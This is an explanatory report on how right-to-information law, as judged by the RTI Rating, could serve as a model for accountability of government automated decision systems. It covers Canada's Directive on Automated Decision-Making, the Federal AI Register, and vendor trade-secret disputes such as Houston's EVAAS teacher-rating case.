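# Michael Karanicolas on right-to-information law as a model for algorithmic accountability

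## The RTI Rating and what it counts as a strong access law

Right-to-information (RTI) law gives people a legal right to obtain information that public bodies hold. Many countries call it freedom of information or access to information. Sweden has had such a law since 1766 and the United States since 1966, but most RTI laws are recent. Access Info Europe and Centre for Law and Democracy's *RTI Rating Data Analysis Series* (2013) counted 95 countries with national RTI laws, and the RTI Rating's *By Country* table listed 142 by mid-2026. Michael Karanicolas, a law professor at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Nova Scotia, came to technology policy from this field. Their later writing applies the standards that advocates use to judge RTI laws to online platforms and to automated decision systems, which are software that makes decisions about people or helps officials make them. Whether this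 works depends a good deal on what the standards are and how well they measure openness.

Dalhousie University lists Karanicolas as Senior Legal Officer at the Centre for Law and Democracy (CLD), a human rights organisation in Halifax, from 2011 to 2017. Karanicolas was also president of the Right to Know Coalition, a group of Nova Scotia organisations, when it complained in 2015 of long delays, excessive fees and overused exceptions in the province's access system (Donovan, *Nova Scotia's Access to Information improvements long overdue, group charges*). Karanicolas later held a fellowship at Yale's Information Society Project from 2019 to 2021, spent three years as the first executive director of UCLA's Institute for Technology, Law & Policy, and then took up the chair in public policy and law at Dalhousie.

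CLD and Access Info Europe produce the RTI Rating, which scores the world's RTI laws. Nothing suggests that Karanicolas designed it. The two organisations launched the method in September 2010, before Karanicolas's listed post began, and Karanicolas is not among the thirteen advisory council members named in the Rating's *Methodology*. Researchers at both organisations do the scoring, and the *Methodology* credits them only as a group. The better guide to Karanicolas's own views from those years is *Entrenching RTI*, a CLD report on constitutional protection of the right, which Karanicolas wrote with Toby Mendel, CLD's executive director. It begins with a summary of international standards whose headings (scope, procedures, exceptions, appeals, promotional measures) nearly match the Rating's.

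### From request to appeal

Canada's federal Access to Information Act, excerpted in the RTI Rating's *Canada* assessment, follows the usual sequence for requests. A person writes to the institution that has the record, giving enough detail for an experienced employee to find it with reasonable effort. They don't have to give a reason. The institution then has thirty days to answer. It can extend the deadline "for a reasonable period of time", with no upper limit, if, for example, the request covers a large number of records.

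The institution must release the record unless an exception, meaning a legal ground for withholding information, applies. If the exception covers only part of the record, the institution must release the rest wherever officials can reasonably separate it. An institution that refuses a request must cite the specific provision it relies on and tell the requester about the right to complain to the Information Commissioner. The Commissioner's office is Canada's information commission, the kind of independent body that hears appeals against refusals and, in stronger systems, can order disclosure. The Canadian Commissioner gained the power to make orders in 2019. A requester who still has not received the record can go to the Federal Court, where the institution must prove that the Act allowed it to refuse.

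Two further rules strongly affect how much secrecy an exception permits. The first is a harm test, under which an exception applies only if disclosure would damage the interest it protects. Without this test, officials can withhold a record simply because it belongs to a category. Section 13 of the Canadian Act, for instance, covers information that other governments supplied in confidence, and officials can rely on it without showing that release would hurt anyone. The second is a public interest override, which applies after the harm test and requires disclosure when the public benefit outweighs the harm. Karanicolas and Mendel draw both rules from declarations by international free-expression monitors and the Council of Europe, and treat them as part of the right itself.

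Canada's public interest override is narrow. It applies only to certain commercial information from third parties, it counts only public health, public safety and environmental protection as public interests, and the benefit must "clearly" outweigh the harm. Even then, the institution "may" disclose the information but does not have to. In March 2026 the Treasury Board Secretariat, the department that runs the access system, proposed a broader override. The Centre for Law and Democracy's *Submission to the 2025 Review of Canada's Federal Access to Information Act* (2026) called the proposal a step in the right direction that falls well short. The Centre wants an override that recognises every public interest, applies whenever the benefit outweighs the harm, and covers mandatory exceptions as well as discretionary ones.

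All of this starts with a request, whereas in proactive disclosure a body publishes information on its own initiative. Karanicolas and Mendel consider proactive disclosure necessary because many people will only ever see what authorities choose to publish. CLD adds in its 2026 submission that it cannot replace requests, because the government decides which categories to publish. Both points seem right for automated decisions. People can hardly ask for records about a system they have never heard of, and a department that publishes only a summary chooses what to leave out.

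### How the Rating turns a law into a number

Access Info Europe and the Centre for Law and Democracy based the Rating on international standards and a comparison of existing laws, tested a draft on several countries, and revised it with the advisory council's help. The Rating has 61 indicators in seven categories. Most indicators are worth 0 to 2 points, and the maximum total is 150. Researchers score each country, and local experts comment on the result when the organisers can find them. The table compares Canada's current scores with the maximum points listed in their *RTI Rating Methodology*.

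| Category | What it asks about | Indicators | Maximum | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of Access | Recognition of the right; presumption of openness | 3 | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Scope | Who can ask; which bodies and records the law covers | 9 | 30 | 14 (47%) |
| Requesting Procedures | Deadlines, fees, help for requesters | 15 | 30 | 20 (67%) |
| Exceptions and Refusals | Grounds for secrecy, harm test, override | 8 | 30 | 13 (43%) |
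| Appeals | Independent review and its powers | 14 | 30 | 26 (87%) |
| Sanctions and Protections | Penalties for obstruction; whistleblowers | 4 | 8 | 6 (75%) |
| Promotional Measures | Training, record-keeping, annual reports | 8 | 16 | 11 (69%) |
| Total | | 61 | 150 | 95 (63%) |

The weights are a judgment, and some are surprising. The harm test and the override are worth 4 points each, so a law with neither could still score 142. Proactive disclosure earns no points. The founders left it out because countries scatter the relevant rules across many statutes, which makes consistent scoring laborious. The Centre for Law and Democracy's *Note on the Application of the RTI Rating Methodology* also argues that open-data programmes had already taken publication far beyond the legal minimum. The omission is reasonable for a scoring exercise, but it means the Rating doesn't measure the part of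 access law most relevant to systems the public doesn't know about.

Indicator 41 scores whether the oversight body has the powers it needs, with one point for reviewing classified documents and one for inspecting the premises of public bodies. Canada gets 2 out of 2 because its Commissioner can enter any premises that a government institution occupies and examine any record to which the Act applies, and no institution may withhold such a record "on any grounds". But a two-point scale leaves little room for nuance. The RTI Rating's *By Indicator detail* also gives 2 out of 2 to Australia, where the commissioner can enter only with consent, and to Greece, where authorities can still invoke secrecy against the ombudsman in matters of national defence, state security and international relations.

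Other indicators work by deduction. For the harm test, a country starts with 4 points and loses one for each exception that lacks the test. Canada has at least a dozen such exceptions, so it scores 0, as would a country with four. It gets 1 out of 4 for its override and 1 out of 4 for letting secrecy clauses in other statutes prevail. These three scores explain much of why Exceptions and Refusals is Canada's weakest category. Scope is its second weakest, mostly because the Act does not cover Parliament or the courts, for which Canada scores 0 out of a combined 8. The Act also excludes private bodies that perform public functions. Canada falls furthest below the worldwide average in Scope, where the RTI Rating puts that average at nearly 80%.

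Canada's total of 95 put it 47th of 142 countries in June 2026. The Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *Domestic and International Access to Information Initiatives* suggests limiting exceptions for information more than 20 years old, adding a public interest override, and covering private bodies that have public functions or significant public funding. Under the Rating's rules, these changes would add at most 1, 3 and 2 points respectively. With all six points, Canada would have 101, level with Sweden and the Bahamas and 38 points behind the leader. CLD warns against drawing strong conclusions from minor differences in score, so a reform that mattered a great deal to requesters might barely affect the ranking.

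### Strong laws and closed governments

The RTI Rating's founders acknowledge that it measures the text of a law and not whether officials follow it. Afghanistan ranks first with 139 points, although the Taliban have governed the country since 2021 and it is not considered a model of open government. Denmark has 64 points and Germany 55.

A comparison across countries supports this objection. In *Legal Rights on the Books and in Practice*, Botero, then executive director of the World Justice Project, compared the Rating with the Project's 2014 scores for open government, which draw on surveys of households and experts about how the rule of law works in everyday life. The correlation was negative, meaning that countries with better laws on paper tended to do worse in practice. Austria and Germany had some of the worst-rated laws but performed very well. Liberia, El Salvador and Sierra Leone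 had excellent laws but performed below average.

Newer laws score higher on the RTI Rating, and none of the more established democracies is in its top 25. A plausible explanation is that states with long traditions of open administration legislated early and never caught up with later standards, while many newer democracies copied the best models available. The correlation between well-drafted laws and secretive governments would then mostly reflect history, and it should not be taken to show that good drafting causes secrecy. It does mean that the ranking can't be read as a list of open governments.

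The founders answer in their 2013 overview that a strong legal framework is "the backbone of a good RTI system" and that the open countries with weak laws are outliers. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Botero's data, since a handful of outliers would not normally make the whole correlation negative. Their practical argument, that the Rating shows legislators exactly which clauses to fix, is stronger. The government of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a province of Pakistan, used the Rating extensively to improve a draft law that then ranked among the world's strongest. Governments can also use the distinction between law and practice as an excuse for not reforming the law. After Canada's previous review of its Act, the Treasury Board Secretariat reported in 2022 that the greatest complaint was poor compliance, and made implementation its starting point. CLD called this a distortion, because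 submission after submission had described structural failings in the Act itself.

The Centre for Law and Democracy (CLD) has since tested practice directly. For Mendel and Vagliano's *Global Comparative Testing of Responses to Requests for Information* (2025), volunteers put the same two questions to public authorities, filing 146 requests in 76 states. Of these requests, 38% received no reply, while a little over half produced some information. Authorities that failed mostly did so by not replying. CLD's *Launch of Report on Global Right to Information Stress Test* (2025) reports almost no refusals that relied on an exception, so harm tests and overrides hardly came into play for these requests.

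Canada's high score for Appeals should also be read with care. According to World Press Freedom Canada's *Transparency trouble at Carney's Privy Council Office*, the Information Commissioner issued 63 disclosure orders against the prime minister's own department in 2025-26, up from 25 two years earlier. The Commissioner does use the power to make orders, but this has evidently not led the department to release records when they are first requested.

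The Centre for Law and Democracy (CLD) built a separate method for assessing how access laws are implemented, the *Right to Information Implementation Assessment* (2023). It covers the central oversight body and individual authorities, and examines the authorities' institutional arrangements (such as trained information officers), proactive disclosure and handling of requests. Assessors file test requests, interview officials and requesters, and collect self-assessment questionnaires. They grade each area red, yellow or green; CLD avoided numerical scores because it did not think the exercise was precise enough. A pilot in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa between July and October 2019 covered 11 authorities.

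Assessors judge each authority against its own country's law and skip any feature that the law lacks. An authority that faithfully applies a weak law can therefore get a green grade, so interpreting the grade also requires the country's RTI Rating, which measures the strength of the law.

### What could carry over to automated decisions

The presumption of openness is probably the easiest feature to apply to algorithms. For example, a department would have to release its records about a benefits-scoring tool unless it could name a ground for refusal, and the requester would not have to show that the tool had harmed them. The Rating's scope indicators already call for access to material in any format, regardless of who produced it, which on a natural reading includes source code, test results and risk assessments.

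Narrow exceptions would matter if the department objected to disclosure. Under a harm test, it would have to explain how releasing a tool's error rates, for example, would cause harm, rather than declare the whole file confidential. The trade secret exception is the hard case, and it arises when a private vendor owns the software.

Independent appeal may be more useful in disputes over algorithms than in ordinary RTI disputes. A requester who cannot see a system's code or documentation will find it hard to argue about whether releasing it would do harm. A commissioner with the powers in indicator 41 can examine the withheld material and decide, if someone in the office understands it.

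Legislators have been least willing to adopt sanctions, which are part of the Rating's lowest-scoring category, with a worldwide average of just over 35%. Canada makes it an offence to destroy or conceal a record to defeat a request, but the maximum fine for obstructing the Commissioner is $1,000, and the Act has no remedy for an institution that fails systematically. More than a third of ordinary requests can go unanswered in countries with RTI laws, so a disclosure rule for automated systems would probably often be ignored too if it carried no penalty.

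## Canada's directive on automated decisions and Karanicolas's assessment of it

In April 2019, Canada's Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, issued the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which sets disclosure rules separate from the Access to Information Act. Departments had until April 2020 to comply. Under the directive's April 2023 text, a department has to assess the risk of a system before using it, publish the assessment, tell people beforehand that software will play a part in a decision, and explain the decision afterwards. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat amended some of these duties in 2025.

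### Which systems count

The directive covers technology that assists or replaces human judgment in an administrative decision, which is an official decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It applies even when an officer makes the final decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated June 2025, gives the example of a program that only summarises a client's information for the officer who decides. Simple rule-based software is also covered if its rules replace someone's judgment. The directive does not cover spam filters, chatbots that direct people to government websites, or a program that rejects applicants under 18 because a regulation requires it.

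About 97 federal institutions must comply with the directive. The Canada Revenue Agency does not have to, because its statute excludes it, and this is a big gap given how many people the agency makes decisions about. The directive also does not cover the Canadian Armed Forces, systems still in testing, or systems from before April 2020 that departments have not significantly modified. National security systems are formally exempt, but the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asks departments to meet every requirement except those that could reasonably be expected to injure national security.

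### How the questionnaire sets the duties

The Algorithmic Impact Assessment is an online questionnaire that a department completes about its own system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the October 2025 version, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75. Questions about data carry the most risk points (55), followed by questions about the system's impact (52). The single question about what kind of decision the system supports is worth at most 8.

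The risk points add up to a raw impact score. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (60 of 75), the tool deducts 15% from that score. The result, as a percentage of the 169-point maximum, determines the impact level. Level I runs up to 25%, Level II to 50%, Level III to 75% and Level IV to 100%. For example, a system with a raw score of 48, or 28%, is at Level II. With the deduction, its score drops to 40.8, or 24%, which puts it at Level I.

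When a department doesn't know the answer to a question, the Secretariat instructs it to choose the option with the lowest score. For the risk questions this seems backwards, since a department that knows less about its system can end up with fewer duties.

Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live. They publish the second version on the Open Government Portal, the federal site for public data. The table lists the main duties at each level in the 2023 text.

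| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published documentation of how the system works | As Level III |
| Explanation after it | General explanation, published | Individual explanation with any refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Published expert review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
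| Who may decide | The system alone | The system alone | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

At every level, departments must test the data and the model for bias before launch, monitor the outcomes, and tell clients about any available way to challenge the decision.

### One assessment, from answers to duties

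Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a machine-learning model for Employment Insurance, the federal unemployment benefit. When new information about a claim arrives, the department must review the claim and recalculate the benefit. This creates about 300,000 work items a year, a number that passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model looks at terminated or dormant claims and predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. Officers can focus on claims likely to change, and the department closes the rest.

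The raw impact score was 30, and 18 of those points came from the data questions. The department scored 4 points for using personal information, 2 for using it in decisions about the same people, 4 for combining several sources and 4 for connecting to other IT systems. It scored 1 point on each of four more questions about the data's security classification and who controlled and collected it.

The other 12 points came from the rest of the questionnaire. The department expected "little to no impact" in five areas, including people's rights and the environment, and each of those answers scores 1 point. It also scored 2 points because the effects would be brief and reversible, 2 for partial automation, 2 because service would be slow without the model, and 1 because the decision concerns social assistance. Its answers that the clients were not particularly vulnerable and that the stakes were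 not very high added no points.

The mitigation answers earned 29 points, too few for the deduction, so the final score stayed at 30 and the system was rated Level I. On the October 2025 scale, 30 points would be about 18% of the maximum, although the department used an earlier version of the questionnaire. At Level I, the department had to publish a general explanation, but it did not have to notify claimants, consult an expert or get approval to operate the system.

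These duties look light given the errors the model can make. The department says the model is 90% accurate at identifying unchanged claims. It says the worst case is that the model marks a claim as unchanged when the claimant is owed more money. Staff make random checks, and an officer will do the recalculation if the claimant asks about the file, but a claimant who has never heard of the model has little reason to ask.

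Some of the answers are careless. The department pasted the same paragraph about reducing the backlog into six of them, including its reasons for expecting little impact on people's rights, equality and dignity. It scored 4 risk points for connecting the system to other IT systems, then claimed a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system with no connections to any other. An expert reviewer might have caught this, but Level I doesn't require one.

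An assessment by the federal immigration department, IRCC (2023), has a different weakness, because it shows how risky the department considers a system's rules but the public may not be able to see the rules themselves. The system scored 52, which put it at Level II, so the department had to consult at least one expert and publish the review or a summary of it. But IRCC stated that it may withhold the rules from the public to protect the integrity of the immigration system.

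### Karanicolas's two requests

In the month the directive took effect, Karanicolas (2019) assessed it in *To Err is Human, to Audit Divine*. Karanicolas wrote that governments had been adopting automated decisions with little transparency or public discussion of how to use them responsibly, and called the directive's transparency provisions "a game-changer in supporting public policy debates".

The Employment Insurance assessment supports this view. Anyone can download it, check the arithmetic and find the contradiction about the closed system. The department probably would not have published any of it without the directive.

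Karanicolas also thought the directive could be improved, particularly by applying it more widely and by giving affected individuals and communities a specific and meaningful procedure for complaints or feedback. He wanted this procedure to include a formal way to raise concerns about biased or otherwise problematic results.

The complaints procedure would go well beyond the directive's rule on recourse, which only obliges departments to tell clients about existing ways to challenge a decision. Bias is also hard to detect from a single case. If the department wrongly closes a claimant's recalculation, the claimant can't tell whether the model makes that mistake more often for, say, seasonal workers. A union or legal clinic that handles hundreds of claims might notice, but the rule on recourse doesn't cover it because it is not the client. Canada's human rights commission accepts discrimination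 complaints, which narrows the gap, but complainants would still need to know that an automated system was involved, and not every systematic error is legally discrimination.

### What the reviews changed

Government reviewers soon agreed with Karanicolas about scope. *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk 'damaging public trust'* (Reevely, 2021) described a 12-page draft review that the news site The Logic had obtained through an access request. The directive then covered only decisions about members of the public, which excluded hiring, promotions and security monitoring in government buildings. The reviewers thought this risked "damaging public trust". They also noted that the directive did not explicitly require departments to test their models for bias. The directive would not have covered the police's use of Clearview AI, a face-matching tool, either, because the tool itself made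 no decisions.

Reevely reported that departments had completed only two of the required assessments by October 2021. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objected that the reviewers had examined the directive's text but not whether anyone was using it. Critics of the RTI Rating make a similar point about access laws.

The third review led to the April 2023 amendments, which addressed much of this. The scope section of the 2023 text does not limit the directive to services for the public, and departments must now test both the model and its data for bias. In its 2025 guide, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat confirms that the directive covers federal employees and gives résumé-screening software as an example. It also lists facial recognition that selects people for extra scrutiny, which resembles the Clearview case.

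The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft from the fourth review, would require departments to record client complaints, unexpected impacts and cases in which staff overrode the system, and to use these records to correct problems. Recourse would have to be "timely, effective, and easy to access". Clients would get notice even at Level I, which would help the Employment Insurance claimants. From Level II upwards, a client refused a benefit would be told the main factors behind the system's output, including how it weighted them, and how officers used that output.

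The Secretariat had adopted at least part of this package by October 2025. Its instructions for the new questionnaire refer to duties in the draft that are not in the 2023 text, including formal approval of each assessment and a second reporting requirement.

Canada has therefore largely granted Karanicolas's request for a wider scope, although the exclusions for the tax agency, the military and national security remain. It has not granted his request for a complaints procedure. Even as drafted, the new rules cover complaints from clients but not from communities, let each department judge complaints about its own system, and don't require it to answer the person who complained.

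### The Federal AI Register

During the third review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat received 20 submissions, and stakeholders called for a public register of automated decision systems. In November 2025 the government released the Federal AI Register, which lists 409 systems at 42 institutions. It is broader than the register stakeholders had asked for because it includes AI tools that make no decisions about anyone, but narrower because it covers only AI, whereas the directive also covers simple rule-based software.

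In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed every entry. They counted the systems by intended user, status, developer and use of personal information. Then they coded the descriptions using a framework for public-sector algorithms that covers the algorithm, the bureaucratic process around it and the discretion of the staff who use it. One author did the initial coding and refined it in discussion with the others. They did not measure agreement between coders, so the counts are more reliable than the interpretations.

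About 86% of the systems are for government employees. About 44% are in development and 39% are in production. Departments built 43% themselves and vendors supplied 38%. Microsoft alone accounts for 46 systems. About 21% use personal information, but another 24% of entries have no information about the data used.

The 86% figure describes who operates the systems, but a tool for employees can still have serious consequences for the public. Fuzzy Search, which the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the Register. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review or interpret the flags. Das and colleagues found similar omissions throughout the Register. Entries describe what the software does and how much work it should save, but rarely explain how staff learn to use it, and many do not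 mention possible errors.

The Register also shows few completed Algorithmic Impact Assessments. Das and colleagues cite a separate count by the Starling Centre at Western University, which found a publicly available government assessment for only 4% of 303 automated tools. This is a poor record for transparency, but it doesn't measure how often departments break the directive. Many such tools translate text or search documents and have no part in administrative decisions, so they may not need an assessment. A fair test would count missing assessments only among the systems that the directive covers.

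Chinook, software the immigration department uses to process visa and permit applications, does not appear in the Register under that name. Das and colleagues could not tell whether the department had left it out or described it differently. Either way, an applicant who has read about Chinook in the news can't look it up. Das and colleagues warn that such registers risk offering "visibility without contestability", a problem close to the gap Karanicolas identified in the directive seven years earlier.

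### The directive beside an RTI law

The following comparison with RTI law is this report's own, not Karanicolas's. It uses four features of access laws: openness, the right to request information, independent appeal, and sanctions.

The directive's greatest strength is that departments must publish an assessment before a system affects anyone, without waiting for a request. However, the department largely decides how much its answers reveal. Under the 2023 text, the department makes information available "where appropriate", which the 2024 draft changed to publication that protects privacy, security and intellectual property. Neither phrase contains a harm test or a public interest override. The guidance on national security systems is stricter, because a department should have reason to expect injury before it skips a requirement.

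The directive gives nobody a right to request anything, but the Access to Information Act still applies to departmental records, and the directive can help people use the Act. For example, the Employment Insurance assessment shows that the department has documented procedures for testing its data for bias and for managing unreliable data, and that neither is public. Someone who has read the assessment can request both by name, without having to guess that they exist.

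The Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer maintains the questionnaire, helps departments complete it and oversees their compliance. Someone who thinks an assessment is wrong, or that a department failed to do a required one, can write to the department or to that office, but cannot appeal to anyone independent of the government. The Information Commissioner could order the department to release its bias-testing procedures if it wrongly refused a request for them. But the Commissioner cannot decide whether the system belongs at Level I, because the Commissioner's power covers only access to records.

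The directive's sanctions are mostly nominal. The 2023 text allows any measure under the Financial Administration Act that the Treasury Board considers appropriate for a breach, which could mean a serious penalty or none. The 2024 draft omitted the section on consequences but gave the Secretariat a new duty to monitor implementation. Administrative Law Matters' *Accountable Automated Decision-making* discusses the directive under the heading of soft law, meaning non-binding rules intended to guide conduct.

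The record of the immigration department (IRCC) gives some idea of how the directive is enforced. In IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a written answer to a member of Parliament, the department reported no finding of non-compliance against itself or any employee, and said it had received a perfect score on the directive in the government's own management review. It had published seven assessments, more than any other federal department or agency. They covered systems as different as refugee sponsorship and visitor records, and all seven resulted in a Level II rating, one level below the point at which a human must make the final decision.

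## Trade secrets and procurement when a vendor owns the system

When someone asks how a system bought from a vendor works, the department may refuse to answer by claiming a trade secret, meaning commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Malone (2022), in *Third Party Record Exemptions in Canada's Access to Information Act*, found that several departments at the centre of federal AI policy routinely invoke such exceptions.

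Karanicolas says little about this problem. The abstracts of Karanicolas's assessment of the directive and *A FOIA for Facebook* (2021), which applies RTI standards to online platforms, mention neither trade secrets nor procurement (government purchasing). In a column for the Halifax newspaper The Coast, Karanicolas complained about delays, missing records and fees (a university wanted $55,000 to reveal how many faculty it had employed over a decade), but not about vendors.

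Karanicolas's work offers two indirect clues to his view of trade secrets. The harm test and public interest override that he and Mendel endorse would presumably apply to trade secrets too. *A FOIA for Facebook* also suggests, as a possible model, the *Documentary Information Disclosure Policy* of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. That policy allows ICANN to withhold trade secrets and commercial information it has not published, but Karanicolas could suggest it as a model without agreeing with every exception. Other scholars make the detailed arguments about vendor secrecy.

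### The software that rated Houston's teachers

*Access to Algorithms* (Bloch-Wehba, 2020) describes a dispute over software that Houston's school district used to evaluate teachers. The software, SAS's Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), was a statistical model that tracked students' test scores to estimate each teacher's effect on them. The district wanted to remove teachers the model rated ineffective, and at least twelve teachers on continuing contracts lost their jobs.

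SAS treated the code as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district. The teachers' union sued. During the lawsuit, SAS let the union's lawyers and experts see the code under a court order that barred them from sharing it. One expert, Jesse Rothstein, inspected the code and concluded that teachers could not "meaningfully verify" their scores. When the union mentioned this conclusion on its website, SAS asked the court to hold the union in contempt, although the post contained no trade secrets. The court refused.

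In 2017 the court allowed the union's due process claim to proceed, because a teacher who can't check a score has no meaningful way to challenge a dismissal based on it. It rejected a separate argument that the model's bias made it irrational. The court did not require SAS to publish anything, and noted that the union could not "put SAS out of business". The district then settled, stopped using EVAAS and paid the union's legal fees, but the public still couldn't see how the model worked.

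### What would have happened to an RTI request

The union got access to the code through a lawsuit. An RTI request would have fallen under Texas law, but the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which covers federal agencies, shows the obstacles well.

An agency only has to release records that it controls. To decide whether it controls a record, federal courts consider what the creator intended, whether the agency can use and dispose of the record, and how far the agency has made it part of its own files. According to Bloch-Wehba, the decisive factor is whether the agency used or relied on the record. Houston's school district relied on the scores but never had the code. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that data which a private organisation generated, owned and kept were not agency records, even though it had a federal grant. A request for the EVAAS code would probably have failed for the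 same reason. A request for the contract, the scores or the district's correspondence with SAS would have had a better chance. But FOIA only covers existing records, so a requester couldn't have used it to make an agency write an explanation of the model.

Even with a copy of the code, the district might not have released it. Under FOIA, an agency normally notifies the contractor when someone requests information that may be confidential, and the contractor can sue to prevent its release. The threat of a lawsuit gives the agency a reason to side with the contractor. Vendors also lobby their customers. When journalists and researchers asked police for data from ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection service, the company sent a memo to cities across the country urging them not to disclose it.

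Texas law was especially favourable to companies at the time. Stewart and Sanders (2019), in *Countering the Privatization of Public Records*, describe a 2015 case in which the Texas Supreme Court let Boeing intervene to keep details of its lease of public property secret, under an exception for information that would give competitors an advantage. The city of McAllen later used the same exception to hide how much money it had lost on a holiday parade with the singer Enrique Iglesias. Texas legislators narrowed the exception in 2019.

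Canada also gives the vendor a role in disclosure decisions. Under the *Access to Information Act*, a department can extend the 30-day deadline when it notifies a company that it intends to disclose information about the company, according to guidance from the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada. Malone criticises this notice system because the company can explain why disclosure would hurt it, but the requester, who is best placed to explain why the public needs the record, isn't part of the discussion. Malone thinks this weakens the department's analysis of the public interest, and wants the requester involved at every stage.

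### Exemption 4 and Canada's third-party exception

FOIA's Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. Under an influential 1974 appeals court ruling, commercial information was confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future or cause "substantial harm" to the supplier's competitive position.

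The Supreme Court rejected the competitive harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual grocery stores received through the federal food assistance programme. The department accepted an order to release the figures, but a food industry trade group intervened and appealed. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private.

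*Argus Leader* probably matters more for documents about how well a system works than for source code. Before the ruling, SAS could easily have argued that competitors would benefit from its code, but it would have had more trouble showing that releasing a validation report would cause substantial competitive harm. Now it might only need to show that it keeps such reports private and that the agency promised confidentiality. An agency can therefore help make the exception apply by signing a confidentiality clause.

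Lower courts have since softened the ruling. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* discusses two appeals court decisions that read Exemption 4 more favourably to disclosure. Congress had amended FOIA in 2016 so that agencies generally must foresee harm to a protected interest before withholding a record. In *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), a federal appeals court applied this rule to Exemption 4 and looked for harm to the supplier's commercial or financial interests. This restores a weaker form of the earlier harm test, but Exemption 4 has no public interest override.

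Section 20 of Canada's Access to Information Act exempts trade secrets, confidential business information that a company supplied to the government, and information whose release could damage a company's competitive position. Only the last of these three exemptions has a harm test. In *Maximizing disclosure* (2015), Canada's Information Commissioner warned that overly broad exceptions lead institutions to apply several overlapping ones to the same information, and section 20 makes this easy.

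Canada's public interest override would rarely help someone investigating a vendor's software. It doesn't apply to trade secrets, and for other business information it is limited to a few public interests, which would not cover a program that wrongly denied people unemployment benefits. Before 2019, US requesters had a clear advantage over Canadian ones when the vendor's information was confidential but not a trade secret, though that advantage is now much smaller.

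### Can access law defeat vendor secrecy?

Bloch-Wehba argues that vendors' secrecy claims should carry less weight when their software makes government decisions. Congress wrote Exemption 4 to protect information that businesses submit to the government, such as customer lists and sales statistics. Bloch-Wehba finds little evidence that Congress also meant to protect the methods agencies use to decide people's rights. On this view, software at the core of government decisions should generally be a public record regardless of its licence, and courts should distrust contracts that keep it secret.

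Bloch-Wehba also objects to disclosure that reaches only the people in a lawsuit. In Idaho, people with disabilities challenged a secret formula that set their budgets under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The state offered to show them the formula if they promised to discuss it only in appeals and court proceedings, but they did not accept. The state eventually agreed to give the budget tool to anyone in the programme who asked, and to release most of the same material under Idaho's public records law. An RTI law can achieve this wider disclosure through a journalist's request for the records, so people who have just lost their benefits don't have to sue.

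The argument is optimistic as an account of current US law. Bloch-Wehba acknowledges that courts have rarely considered requests for proprietary decision-making tools. The Idaho plaintiffs could rely on a federal requirement that the budget method be "open to public inspection", which most automated decision systems don't have to meet. In Illinois, a newspaper defeated the Cook County assessor's attempt to withhold a computer-assisted method for valuing property, but the assessor had relied on an exception for internal deliberations, not trade secrets.

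*Argus Leader* is a bigger problem for Bloch-Wehba's argument. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive harm requirement because it was inconsistent with FOIA's wording, and judges who read the statute this closely seem unlikely to add an unwritten rule for decision-making software. The argument is stronger as a case for changing laws and contracts. In a later essay, *Transparency's AI Problem*, Bloch-Wehba is more doubtful about how much access law can achieve.

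### Dealing with secrecy in the contract

Canada's directive is meant to secure access before a dispute begins. Under its 2021 text, from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, a department that licenses proprietary software for an automated decision system must obtain every released version and keep it safe. The government must retain the right to access and test the system when a specific audit, investigation, enforcement action or court case requires it. It must also be able to authorise outside reviewers to audit the software.

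These terms would have helped Houston's district, which couldn't inspect the model it used to dismiss people. They would also help with the question of control, because the department would at least have a copy of the code. But they mostly give access to the government, not the public. The department must protect the software against unauthorised disclosure, and could still refuse an RTI request under section 20. The 2021 text requires departments to publish any audit results and a description of the training data, but only for systems at Levels III and IV.

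The directive goes further for custom code that the government owns. The department must release this code unless the code processes highly classified data, the Access to Information Act would allow the department to withhold it, or the government's Chief Information Officer grants an exemption. Even when it releases the code, the department decides who can access it. If a department pays a vendor to build a system but lets the vendor own the code, the directive does not require the department to release it.

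The directive does not bind vendors directly, so a department that wants these rights has to put them in the contract.

Coglianese and Lampmann (2021) recommend that agencies use contracts to address trade secrets and transparency, data privacy and security, impact statements and audits, and public participation. Canada's vendor clauses cover audits and secure storage but give the public no part in choosing or reviewing a system. Prior and Rowe (2022), in *Procuring Algorithmic Transparency*, propose that agencies negotiate disclosure terms for each purchase when they first acquire the software. This seems fairer to vendors than a court fight years later, because they can decide what to reveal, and at what price, before they agree to sell. Governments often have bargaining power too, because, as Bloch-Wehba points out, they are the main or only customers of many companies that sell automated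 decision systems.

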